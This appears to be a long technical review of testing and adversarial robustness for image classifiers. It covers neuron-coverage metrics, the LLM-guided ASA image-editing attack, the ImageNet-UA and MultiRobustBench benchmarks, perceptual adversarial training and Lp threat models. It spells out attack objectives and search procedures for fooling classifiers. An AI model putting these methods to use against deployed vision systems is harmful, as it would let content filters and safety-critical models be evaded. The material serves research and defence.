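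Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues proposed finer measures of coverage in *DeepGauge* (2018). The best known is k-multisection coverage. The tester records each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data, divides that range into k equal sections, and calculates the share of all sections that the test suite reaches. If every neuron in the toy network ranges from 0 to 1 and k is 4, there are 20 sections. Images A and B reach eight of them, so coverage is 40%.

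Boundary coverage counts neuron outputs above or below the range seen in training, where a network may behave strangely. Strong activation coverage counts only outputs above that range. Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer for at least one input.

To show that these measures were useful, Ma and colleagues added adversarial examples to ordinary test suites and found that coverage usually rose. But with measures like these, adding any input never lowers coverage. It would be more useful for testers to know whether suites with higher coverage find more failures.

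### Whether coverage can tell a tester to stop

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) argued that earlier papers had probably given coverage credit for what the adversarial search had achieved. Fine-grained coverage measures, such as DeepGauge's, divide a network's behaviour into a huge number of small regions. In preliminary experiments, Li and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout these regions, but very few natural images. If failures are nearly everywhere, a search designed to cause them will find plenty in any region.

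Full coverage can also be very easy to reach, and it doesn't mean a network has been tested thoroughly. Pei and colleagues got 100% neuron coverage on their ImageNet networks in about 45 seconds, starting from 35 photographs. They left out the fully connected layers because some neurons there were very hard to activate. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) report finding new failures after coverage had reached 100%.

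One reason is that coverage treats each neuron separately. A single image that activates all five neurons of the toy network gives 100% coverage, although five neurons can be on or off in 32 combinations. Harel-Canada and colleagues illustrate this with a driving network in which one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A picture with both covers the two neurons but doesn't test how the network handles a stop sign on an empty road. The 268-neuron digit network has about 10⁸⁰ combinations, though many may never occur.

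The same team ran the largest test of neuron coverage described here. They modified PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack by adding a term that rewards spreading activity evenly over a layer's neurons, which tends to raise coverage. By varying the weight of this term and other settings, they made 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks, which covered digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and driving. They calculated how strongly coverage correlated with three qualities of a test suite: how often the images fooled the network, how natural they looked according to two automatic scores, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes. They calculated 64 correlations for each quality and counted those of at least 0.7 as strong.

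| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation with coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Images fool the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Images look natural | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Answers spread over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Altering images to raise coverage can distort a test suite by making many of them resemble the same class. In one experiment with digits, images of 8 tended to activate more neurons than images of other digits. When the researchers altered an evenly mixed set of digits to raise coverage by about 40%, the network labelled 45% of them as 8.

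The study's design probably explains part of the negative result on fooling the network. A search with two goals has less freedom to pursue either, and the average attack success rate fell from 65% with no coverage term to 35% with the heaviest weighting. The added term also barely raised coverage on some networks. For one CIFAR-10 network, coverage at a threshold of 0.2 rose by only about 4% of its original value, so the correlations for that network compare test suites with nearly the same coverage. The study therefore does not prove that high coverage is harmful in itself, and Harel-Canada and colleagues say they do not consider the measure useless. But any search guided by coverage faces the same trade-off, and DeepXplore also found fewer disagreements when it tried to increase coverage.

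Defenders of coverage accepted much of this criticism and tried to build a better measure. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, agree that neurons do not work independently and that an on-or-off threshold discards too much information. Their measure, NLC, uses the variance of each neuron's output over the test suite and the covariance of each pair of neurons in a layer, which measures how much their outputs rise and fall together. NLC averages the absolute values of these numbers within each layer, then adds up the averages. They tested it on nine networks for images and text, and report that it tracks the diversity of a test suite and that searches guided by it find more errors and more varied ones.

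Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. If two test images give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more images with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger suite tests everything the smaller one did. Yuan and colleagues had partly anticipated this and let the score change only when it rises, but this makes the score depend on the order of the images. If the +5 and −5 images come first, the score rises from 25 to 62.5. If they come last, it stays at 100. In experiments on real networks, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%.

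NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't convert it into a percentage or use it to decide when to stop. Yuan and colleagues answer that developers should make it as large as they can. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could still help guide a search for failures, and they don't object to the design of the experiments on that use. They also reject the assumption that a test suite full of adversarial examples should have high coverage. A suite made only of extreme cases may find many faults and still leave most ordinary inputs untested.

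*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) describes a problem that would remain even if a coverage measure had all the desired properties. High coverage means that the test suite activates many of the features the network learned in training. If the training data lacked a real-world feature, the network may have no neuron for it. A test suite that also lacks the feature can still score well, even though an attacker may use that feature.

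### Testing and proof

A test can show that a failure exists, but a search that finds no failures may have missed some. A proof rules out failures only within the set of inputs someone specified. The certified MNIST model in Croce and Hein's study, for example, has no guarantee for rotated digits.

Testing can be as conclusive as proof if there are few enough cases to try them all. DeepXplore's lighting rule adds the same amount to every pixel value. With whole-number steps on an 8-bit image, there are at most 511 versions, from 255 steps darker to 255 steps brighter. A developer can run all of them and know whether any such change fools the model on that image. Those results don't show whether a patch could fool it. A patch of 10 by 10 colour pixels has 300 values and 256³⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 700 digits. These are too many to try, so the developer needs either a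 mathematical argument or a search that may miss something.

Testing has an advantage when the permitted changes are hard to write down, because a tester, unlike someone writing a proof, needs only a way to produce examples and judge the answers. No simple formula describes all pictures of the same street in the rain, but a generative model can generate some of them. DeepRoad, a successor to DeepTest, used such a model to add rain or snow to driving scenes and exposed faulty behaviour that earlier tests had not found, according to Harel-Canada and colleagues. It did not use coverage to guide the search.

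### Automated search over kinds of change

In DeepXplore and DeepTest, people choose the image changes and the program chooses the details. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) describes a newer method, Adversarial Scenario Attack (ASA), in which a language model helps choose the changes. The attacker can see the classifier's confidence scores but not its parameters, and can submit at most 100 images for each photograph under attack.

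A vision-language model looks at the photograph and its correct label y. It proposes three editing instructions, one for the background, one for the weather and atmosphere, and one for the material or colour of surfaces. An image editor that follows written instructions carries out each edit. ASA submits the results to the classifier and gives each instruction p the score

J(p) = max over c ≠ y of F_c(x_p) − F_y(x_p)

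where x_p is the edited photograph and F_c is the classifier's confidence in class c. A positive score means that the classifier now prefers a wrong label. If no edit succeeds, the language model gets the scores and writes new instructions, with more specific versions of the best one and none of the features that the weaker ones had in common. ASA also joins instructions with "and", and keeps a combination only if its score is higher than before. When an edit fools the classifier, the language model compares it with the original and decides whether the main object is still the same and the edit looks plausible. If not, the search continues.

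Song, Go and Jung tested ASA on eight ImageNet classifiers. It succeeded on 77.9% of photographs for the most resistant classifier and 97.7% for the least resistant. Successful attacks took an average of 6 to 15 submissions, depending on the classifier. On the most resistant classifier, the best of four earlier attacks succeeded on 20.9% of photographs with the same limit of 100 submissions. The comparison is somewhat uneven because most attacks of the earlier kind have to stay close to the original pixels, while ASA can redraw the whole background.

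The two classifiers with adversarial training were the easiest to fool, at 95.9% and 97.7%. This fits the earlier evidence that training against small pixel changes gives little protection against some other kinds of change. But both classifiers are also older designs, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of their training from the effect of their age.

The researchers also tested whether successful instructions worked on photographs that ASA had not used. They applied each instruction unchanged to other pictures of the same class, 21,500 in all, and tested the results on 11 classifiers. The average error rate was between 41.8% and 43.8%, depending on which classifier the instructions came from. By their description, this count includes pictures that a classifier would have got wrong without any edit. Instructions from a simpler version of ASA, with no guidance on categories, no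 feedback and no combining, produced error rates of 26.7% to 31.3%. The full search therefore added 12 to 15 percentage points, which is better evidence of reusable weaknesses than the raw error rates.

The same language model writes the instructions and judges the edited pictures, and the researchers support its judgements with automatic measures of similarity and image quality. If the model accepts pictures that no longer show the same object, the success rates are too high.

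Song, Go and Jung note that nobody knows in advance which natural change to a given photograph will expose a weakness. ASA can find specific scenes and combinations that nobody wrote down. But the researchers supplied the three categories, and earlier papers had already described attacks with backgrounds, weather and surface appearance. ASA also excludes replacing the object and any corruption that looks unnatural, so it could not have found the stripes that a flickering lamp leaves in a camera's image.

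A developer could remove the categories and let the language model suggest any edit. The space of possible tests would be much larger, limited by what the model can describe, what the editor can draw and what the judge accepts as the same object. Each test would still be a single edited photograph. The tests would miss sound that disturbs a camera's stabiliser, or a pattern that makes a stereo camera match the wrong stripes, unless someone added the sensor to the test.

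## Experiments with attacks the defender has not seen

Researchers can imitate the discovery of a new attack by holding some attacks back. They train a model against certain attack types, or against none, and then test it with others that its designers did not use. Successful attacks are more likely to be published, but these experiments can apply the same attacks to every model and report all the results. They measure how much of a model's protection carries over to attacks that were not known in advance. Providing such protection is harder than retraining a model once an attack is known.

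### One recipe for many attacks

Such a test needs many different attacks, and most earlier attacks came with their own search methods. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark called ImageNet-UA, with six attacks meant only for testing. In 2023 Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues published a new edition with nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new, and a different scoring method. Scores from the two editions can't be compared.

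All nineteen attacks in the 2023 edition follow one recipe. The attacker writes a function A that takes an image x and a list of numbers δ and returns an altered image:

x′ = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The numbers in δ control the alteration, and ε limits their size, measured by the L-infinity or L2 norm. The function A has to be differentiable so that the attacker can calculate how the image changes when any number in δ changes slightly. PGD can then search over δ instead of the pixels, using backpropagation through the model and then A to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ. Even a small limit on δ may allow large changes to the pixels.

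The Wood attack is a simple example. It lays a pattern of rings over the picture, like the grain in a sawn log, using the formula

F(u, v) = sin(√(u² + v²))

The square root gives the distance from the centre of the pattern. As that distance grows, the sine rises and falls, which produces light and dark rings. Changing the numbers in δ alters these waves and so moves the rings. At the benchmark's medium strength, no number in δ may exceed 0.05, and PGD takes 80 steps to find a harmful pattern.

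Wood is one of eight core attacks. Snow adjusts the intensity of individual snowflakes, Kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons, Glitch cuts the picture into bars and shifts their colours, Pixel makes it blocky, and Gabor covers it with a noise texture. JPEG changes the image in its compressed form. Elastic adapts the smooth warping of StAdv and is the only one of the nineteen attacks that was not new. Kaufmann and colleagues call the average accuracy over these eight UA2. They left the other eleven for developers to tune defences on.

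Raters answered multiple-choice questions about the images to check that people could still recognise the objects. They were right on 95.4% of unaltered images and 91.2% of attacked ones. Glitch was the exception, at 80.2%, and the raters marked another 16% of its images as corrupted or ambiguous. Some of a model's errors on Glitch are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because a person might have failed too.

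The attacks are much stronger when δ is optimised than when it is chosen at random. An ordinary ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 55.2% accuracy across the attacks with random δ and 1.6% with optimised δ. A ResNet-50 trained against L2 changes did worse than the ordinary network with random δ (43.2%) but better with optimised δ (13.9%). A test with random snow or random rings would therefore have ranked the two networks in the wrong order for a defender who expects an attacker.

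### How much protection carries over

The table gives results from the 2023 edition on ImageNet. The third column is accuracy under PGD with an L-infinity limit of 4/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Small pixel changes | UA2 | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% (JPEG and Kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% (Kaleidoscope) |
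| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% (Kaleidoscope) |
| DINOv2 | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% (Snow) |

Training against small pixel changes gave a little protection against quite different kinds of attack, but lowered clean accuracy by at least 20 percentage points. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training over L-infinity training as a baseline. Their evidence for this is weaker than the averages suggest, because almost all of the difference comes from the JPEG attack, under which the L2-trained network kept 39.7% accuracy and the L-infinity-trained one 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the two networks averaged 10.2% and 10.4% respectively.

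DINOv2 is a large network pretrained on a huge collection of unlabeled images. It had the highest UA2 in the paper's main comparison, even though it had no adversarial training. It differs from ResNet-50 in size, design and training data, so the experiment doesn't show which of these helped. A vision transformer, a newer design than ResNet-50, came close, with a UA2 of 25.8% after L-infinity training.

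There is also good reason to doubt DINOv2's UA2 score of 27.7%. When Kaufmann and colleagues replaced plain PGD with two of the four procedures in AutoAttack, DINOv2's accuracy under small pixel changes fell from 15.3% to zero, while the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50's fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. DINOv2 had looked robust because PGD failed to find the pixel changes that fool it, as also happens with defences that mask their gradients. UA2 relies on PGD as well, so a better search over δ might lower that score too.

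Other comparisons also suggest that large-scale pretraining helps somewhat. UA2 was 10.6% for an older version of the ConvNeXt network and 19.1% for a newer version of the same size (198 million parameters), which added self-supervised pretraining and a new kind of layer. These results are from 2023, and models have grown a great deal since. Small pixel changes, the oldest attack type, still fooled commercial assistants when Zhang and colleagues tried them in 2026. They had no control over how the companies had trained the models, so this wasn't a held-out experiment.

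### When stronger training makes things worse

The 2019 edition shows more clearly the effect of training harder against one attack type. Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each against one of eight attacks at a particular strength. For the main score, they used the six attacks other than L-infinity and L2: L1 (which limits the sum of all pixel changes), Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor.

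Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so they compared each network with specialists. For an attack A at six strengths ε₁ to ε₆,

UAR(A) = 100 × [ sum of Acc(A, ε_k) ] / [ sum of ATA(A, ε_k) ]

Acc is the accuracy of the network under test. ATA is the best accuracy achieved at that strength by adversarial training against attack A itself. A network that averages 30% accuracy scores 50 if the networks trained against A average 60%. The mean of the six scores is called mUAR.

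The networks below differ in the L-infinity limit used in training, given in steps out of 255. The third column gives the same kind of score for L-infinity attacks.

| Limit in training | Clean accuracy | Score against L-infinity | mUAR (six other attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
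| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

As the limit rises to 4, the network becomes more resistant to both L-infinity attacks and other attacks. Beyond 8, it keeps improving against L-infinity attacks for a while but gets worse, on average, against the others. A designer who tested only with L-infinity attacks would choose a limit of 16 and miss the loss of protection against other attacks.

Kang and colleagues think the network fits L-infinity changes so closely that it generalises less well. The drop in clean accuracy may contribute, since a network that makes more mistakes on unaltered images will make more on altered ones, but it can't be the main explanation. Their strongest L2 training lowered clean accuracy further, to 68.3%, and that network still had an mUAR of 50.5, close to the best L2 result of 50.7.

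Training against L-infinity and L2 pixel changes together hardly helped. It took twice the computation of L2 training and raised the best mUAR from 50.7 to 50.9. By comparison, networks trained on a single attack typically scored above 80 on that attack, and often above 90. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits and uses no adversarial examples, raised the mUAR of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 without the usual loss of clean accuracy.

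### Bounding what people notice

The results so far suggest that defending against a few attacks does not prepare a model well for others. Some researchers think defenders should not work from a list of attacks at all. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed can warp, recolour or compress an image, or use a method nobody has thought of yet, but the result must look the same as the original to a person. A defender could therefore set a single limit on changes to an image, based on what people notice, regardless of how the attacker made them. A model that resisted every change within that limit would resist every unnoticeable attack, including those nobody has invented.

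Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, turned this idea into a training method. They start from a true perceptual distance, meaning how different two images look to people. No computer can calculate that, so they replace it with LPIPS, a distance that other researchers had developed from the internal signals of neural networks. To compare two images, LPIPS runs each through a network, records the outputs of every layer, rescales them so that large layers don't dominate, and joins them into one long list φ(x). The distance is

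d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

When a picture moves slightly to one side, the network still detects much the same edges and textures, so the distance d between the original and shifted pictures stays fairly small. The neural perceptual threat model lets the attacker use any image x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original image.

An attacker can't clip an image back into this set as easily as into an Lp ball, because a network defines its boundary. The main attack in the paper, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), uses a penalty instead. It looks for the x′ that maximises

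ℓ(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

where ℓ measures how strongly the model prefers a wrong label. The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows steadily outside it. If the search ends outside, LPA makes λ ten times larger and runs again, and it moves the final image inside if necessary. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is ordinary adversarial training with a faster version of this attack. The distance can come from a separate network, such as AlexNet, or from the network in training.

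Laidlaw and colleagues tested PAT-trained models against five attacks that PAT had not used in training: L-infinity and L2 changes, JPEG, StAdv and recolouring. They reported union accuracy, the share of images a model classifies correctly under all five. On 100 ImageNet classes, this was 0.5% after L-infinity training, 12.3% after L2 training and 32.5% after PAT. Accuracy on unattacked images was 72.6% after PAT, slightly below the 75.3% after L2 training.

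On CIFAR-10 they also had enough computing power to train a network on all four of the attacks in the test there (the same list without JPEG), using the most harmful one for each image. It reached a union accuracy of 21.4%. PAT reached 21.9% with its own network's distance and 27.8% with AlexNet's, in about a quarter of the training time and without training on any of the four. The AlexNet version had much lower clean accuracy, 71.6% compared with 84.0%. Training on all four attacks also made the network weaker against each one than training on that attack alone. Its L-infinity accuracy, for example, was 25.7%, about half that of a network trained only on L-infinity. Theorists have proved that this kind of trade-off exists in some simple cases.

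They attribute this to LPIPS giving similar distances to changes that people find about equally visible. A barely visible warp can be many times larger in L2 or L-infinity distance than a barely visible patch of noise. An Lp ball big enough to include both would also include images too badly damaged for any network to learn to classify.

### Where the perceptual approach falls short

PAT does much worse against LPA, an attack designed for PAT's own threat model. Under LPA, the best network on the hundred ImageNet classes kept 2.4% accuracy, and the best on CIFAR-10 kept 9.8%. PAT is meant to protect against every change people would miss, but the trained networks resist some familiar kinds of these changes and misclassify almost all images when the attacker can search the whole set. These results don't settle whether this is the right set to defend against, since a better training method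 might do better on it.

The choice of test attacks may also have favoured PAT. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) points out that the LPIPS attack is the strongest of those in the test and contains a large part of the others. The network had not trained on the test attacks themselves, but the range of perturbations it had trained on already covered much of what they could produce. Supporters of PAT would say that the purpose of the method is to train on a range broad enough to cover other attacks.

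PAT did less well on attacks developed elsewhere. In the 2023 ImageNet-UA tests, again on a hundred classes, PAT had a UA2 of 26.2% and the best Lp-trained network had 25.0%, according to the results table (the text gives 22.6% for the Lp-trained network). Much of the difference from the earlier result probably comes from the kind of attack, since polygons and snowflakes are easy to see and so fall outside what PAT was meant to cover. UA2 is also an average, whereas PAT's advantage in the earlier result was largest in union accuracy.

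Visible attacks are a serious omission. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that patches fall outside their threat model. Their model also excludes the stickers on Eykholt and colleagues' stop sign, the printed commands that misled drones, and most of the altered adverts that got past content filters. Those attackers needed people to recognise the picture or ignore the change, but they didn't need the change to be invisible.

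Another objection is that a neural network calculates the distance, and neural networks can be fooled. AlexNet, which gave the best match to human judgement, is also the network that Szegedy and colleagues fooled into classifying a variety of images as ostriches. The network could assign a small distance to two pictures that people find obviously different, so an attack within the limit would be visible. A more dangerous error for the defender would be to assign a large distance to pictures that look the same to people, since an invisible attack could then fall outside the set that the defence covers. This error also seems quite plausible, because an ordinary adversarial example works by making a small change to the image that produces a large change inside the network.

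Laidlaw and colleagues partly answered this by showing online workers pairs of images, one second each, and asking whether they were the same. They collected about 14,000 judgements, covering seven attacks at three strengths. The distance computed with AlexNet correlated closely with how often people noticed a change (r = 0.94). Two of the seven attacks, including LPA, search for the most harmful image within an LPIPS limit, so they would have exposed the first kind of error if it were common. Even the distance computed with an untrained network matched people's judgements better than L2 did, which suggests that the match doesn't depend entirely on features an attacker could exploit.

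The second kind of error is harder to rule out this way. All seven attacks tried to fool a classifier, and none tried to find an invisible change with as large an LPIPS distance as possible. The correlation also uses averages for each attack, which could hide individual pictures where the distance is badly wrong. PAT might reduce this error by taking the distance from the network it is training, which should become harder to fool as training goes on. But the definition of "close" then changes throughout training, and high accuracy under the final distance would still need checking with people.

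### Limiting how far the features move

Dai and colleagues took a more general approach in their 2022 paper. They asked when robustness to the attacks in training, which they call the source S, should extend to a larger set of attacks, the target T. They divide a network into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final classifier, which turns those numbers into scores for the labels. The variation of h over an attack space N is

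V(h, N) = average over x of [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

For each image, the variation is the largest difference in features between any two altered versions. If it is small, an attacker can't change the features much.

The theorem says that extending the attack space from S to T raises the average worst-case loss by a limited amount:

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

Here σ limits how fast the scores can change as the features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change as the scores change. Because S lies inside T, the worst image in S and the worst image in T are both in T. Their features therefore differ by at most the maximum in the definition, their scores by at most σ times that maximum, and their losses by at most ρ times the difference in scores. With ρ at 1, σ at 2 and a variation of 0.1, the loss can rise by at most 0.2.

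The defender doesn't know T and so can't calculate V(h, T), but can calculate V(h, S), which variation regularisation penalises during training. Dai and colleagues assume an "expansion function", which converts the source variation into a limit on the target variation and shrinks to zero as the source variation does. This assumption seems reasonable if T is only a slightly larger ball, but there may be no useful function for an entirely different kind of attack. For example, a network's features could barely move when pixels change slightly but move a lot when a patch appears. The definition allows the function to be infinite, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee.

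Dai and colleagues report that adding the penalty to PAT improved accuracy under LPIPS-based attacks by 21%. In tests by Kaufmann and colleagues, the penalty raised PAT's UA2 from 26.2% to 29.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 69.4%.

### The average attack and the worst one

UA2 and mUAR are averages over attacks. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) also measured the worst case, and the models did much worse by that measure. They tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine attack types: L1, L2 and L-infinity changes, StAdv, Elastic, recolouring, two JPEG attacks and LPIPS-bounded changes. They used each type at 20 strengths, for a total of 180 attacks. None of the models had been trained on all 180.

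For each attack P, they divided the model's accuracy by that of a specialist, a small network called ResNet-18 trained on exactly that attack:

ratio(P) = 100 × acc(model, P) / acc*(P)

A model's average score is the mean of these ratios, and its worst-case score is the lowest of them. A model trained on L1, L2 and L-infinity changes with additional data had the highest average score, 67.76. A model trained only on L2 changes, with a million synthetic images added, came second with 65.44. Its training used less than 3% of the attacks in the test. So even training on one attack type gives some protection, on average, against others.

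The highest worst-case score was 3.30, for PAT with variation regularisation, compared with 3.04 for PAT alone. Each score is the model's accuracy as a percentage of a specialist's accuracy. Since a specialist's accuracy can't exceed 100%, the best model's accuracy on its worst attack was at most 3.3%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Accuracy can fall below the level of guessing because the attacker keeps searching until the model's answer is wrong.

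The worst-case score looks somewhat harsher than it is because the attacks cover a wide range of strengths. L-infinity changes went up to 0.1, or about 25 steps out of 255, while the models with L-infinity training had used a limit of 8 steps. A single extreme setting can bring the whole score close to zero. Dividing by the specialist's accuracy partly corrects for this, because a specialist also does worse on larger changes.

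Changes that improve the average score don't necessarily improve the worst-case score. In separate experiments with PAT, Dai and colleagues found that longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case, mainly because of the Elastic attack. Training on another million synthetic images raised the average and left the worst case about the same. The three models with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth, fifth and sixth by average score, and had the lowest clean accuracies of the 16 models.

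The CIFAR-10 results of Laidlaw and colleagues show how the two ways of scoring can come apart on the same data:

| Training | L-infinity | L2 | StAdv | Recolouring | Mean | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 37.2% | 4.0% |
| PAT, AlexNet distance | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 48.5% | 27.8% |

If a service received equal numbers of images from four groups of attackers, each using a different method, the L2-trained network would classify 37.2% of the images correctly, which is poor but may still be useful. If a single attacker could try all four methods on each image, the network would classify only 4.0% correctly. Average accuracy is the appropriate measure when attackers can't choose their method or don't adapt, and union accuracy is appropriate when an attacker can keep trying until a method works.

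Adding an attack to the test can raise or lower the average, but it can only lower union accuracy or leave it unchanged. For example, adding three more kinds of small pixel change would probably raise the L2-trained network's average without any change to the network. A low union accuracy therefore remains evidence against a model even after more attacks are added, as long as its users care about the attacks tested. A high union accuracy can fall when somebody finds another attack, and a model with a high average can still do badly against a particular attack, even one already in the test.

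### Held out, but already invented

Researchers already know the held-out attacks they use to test a model, even though the model was not trained on them. Kaufmann and colleagues define unforeseen robustness as average accuracy over a distribution of attackers, then represent that distribution by their eight core attacks with equal weights. Nobody can randomly sample attacks that have not been invented yet, so nobody can check how well the eight represent them.

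The researchers also selected the attacks for convenience. Each had to be differentiable, quick to compute, usable on any set of photographs and independent of a generative model. These are sensible requirements for a benchmark, but they exclude pictures made from scratch and attacks that depend on the camera or on a model's ability to read. Even among the new attacks, four (Snow, Fog, JPEG and Pixel) started as ordinary image corruptions in an earlier benchmark, and the researchers made them differentiable so that an attacker could optimise them.

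The experiments are still better evidence of how a defence will handle unforeseen attacks than a test on the attacks used in training. A defence that did well on polygons, warps and wood grain without training on any of them would have learned something general, and it would be reasonable to expect some protection from the next attack too. So far, defences have scored too low to give much support to that expectation.

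As with the published attack families, a low score against an attack doesn't mean the attack was hard to foresee. Elastic was among the hardest attacks in *MultiRobustBench*, where the best of the 16 models averaged 38.48% of the specialists' accuracy against it. Yet it adapts StAdv, which was public before most of those defences existed.

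## Why no finite list covers the possible attacks

A complete list of attacks exists in principle. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images is finite, although it has about 7,400 digits. The list could also have a single entry covering every change after which a person would still give the same answer. A defender can't compute with either version. A defence that fails on held-out attacks might only have needed a longer list in training, but there are several reasons, some much stronger than others, to doubt that a manageable list of usable entries could be complete.

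### A set with no formula

Most defences use a limit on distance from the original image to stand for "looks the same to a person". Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, ask whether such a limit is necessary and sufficient. If some images that look the same fall outside the limit, it isn't necessary, and the defence will miss some attacks. If some images within the limit look different, it isn't sufficient, and training may teach the model to keep the original label on an image that a person would label differently.

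Lp limits fail both tests. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 images that Engstrom and colleagues had rotated and shifted. A person sees the same dog or horse as in the original, but each image was at an L2 distance of at least 15.83 from its original, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A common limit for L2 attacks on this dataset is 0.5.

To test sufficiency, they ran three online studies with 399 participants in all. Some people labelled unaltered images, and others labelled versions altered to mislead people as well as networks. When the researchers changed about 4% of the pixels in handwritten digits, comparable to earlier attacks, people gave the correct label only 3% of the time. The usual limits therefore allow images that mislead people, though this doesn't mean that published adversarial examples do. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a similar example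 without any attack. Some MNIST digits were closer to a different digit than to a noisy copy of themselves, as measured by L2 and two other pixel distances.

A better distance might solve this, but *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) proves that finding a perfect one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. A perfect distance would always put two images of the same class closer together than two images of different classes. A developer could then keep one labelled image of each class and give any new image the label of the nearest one. This classifier would never make a mistake, so the developer would no longer need a defence.

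The proof doesn't rule out useful approximations, such as the perceptual distance LPIPS. A defender can also learn an attack space from examples. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) describes how to train a generative model on altered images and then defend against the range of changes the model can produce, including changes in lighting. This method needs recorded examples of the changes instead of a formula, but a defender can't collect examples of an attack type that nobody has thought of.

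Even a perfect account of human vision would not settle what attackers can do, because many of them don't need to preserve a particular picture. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish five kinds of attacker by what they can submit:

| Limit on the attacker | What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | A given picture with changes nobody can detect | No convincing case found in 2018 |
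| Content-preserving | A given picture with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious | Anything that looks genuine | A disguise that security guards accept |
| Content-constrained | Anything that carries the intended content | An advert drawn from scratch to get past a spam filter |
| Unconstrained | Anything at all | An object that unlocks a stolen phone |

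People watching a pirated match tolerate obvious cropping, and the spammer and the phone thief have no original picture to stay close to. Zhang and colleagues' later attacks on commercial assistants are a better case for changes that people can't see. Gilmer and colleagues' objection to a fixed boundary still applies there, because whether someone notices a change depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to check for differences.

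Some attacks are also hard to describe mathematically. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) gives fake eyeglasses, stickers and 3D-printed objects as examples. The set of possible changes grows when developers add a sensor or let the model read text.

### How the balls fit together

A defender could accept an imperfect list and start with the sets that researchers already use. On CIFAR-10, these are usually an L-infinity ball with a limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, and an L2 ball with a radius of 0.5. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values by 8/255, the L2 distance is

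√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74

which is more than three times the L2 limit. If the attacker changes a single value by 0.5, the L2 distance is exactly 0.5, but the change is 16 times the L-infinity limit. A picture made of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, falls outside both balls when it moves sideways by one pixel, because every black value becomes white and every white value becomes black.

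| Change | Largest single change | L2 distance | Inside which ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | L-infinity only |
| One value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | L2 only |
| Stripes moved by one pixel | 1 | 55.43 | Neither |

Enlarging the L2 ball until it contains the L-infinity ball works much better than the reverse. An L2 ball with a radius of 1.74 contains the whole L-infinity ball. It also lets the attacker turn one pixel from black to white, which rarely matters to a person. But an L-infinity ball that contains the L2 ball needs a limit of 0.5, and the attacker could then turn every picture into the same grey square by setting all its values to 0.5. No classifier could label them all correctly.

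The stripes are worse still, because the original and its shifted copy are 55.43 apart, the largest possible distance between two CIFAR-10 images. Any L2 ball around the original that includes the copy therefore includes every other image too. Photographs have a milder form of the same problem because they are smoother. The distance of 15.83 that Sharif and colleagues measured is enough to change every value in a picture by about 73 steps out of 255. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the same study showed that changes of 25 steps can reliably make people mislabel CIFAR-10 pictures.

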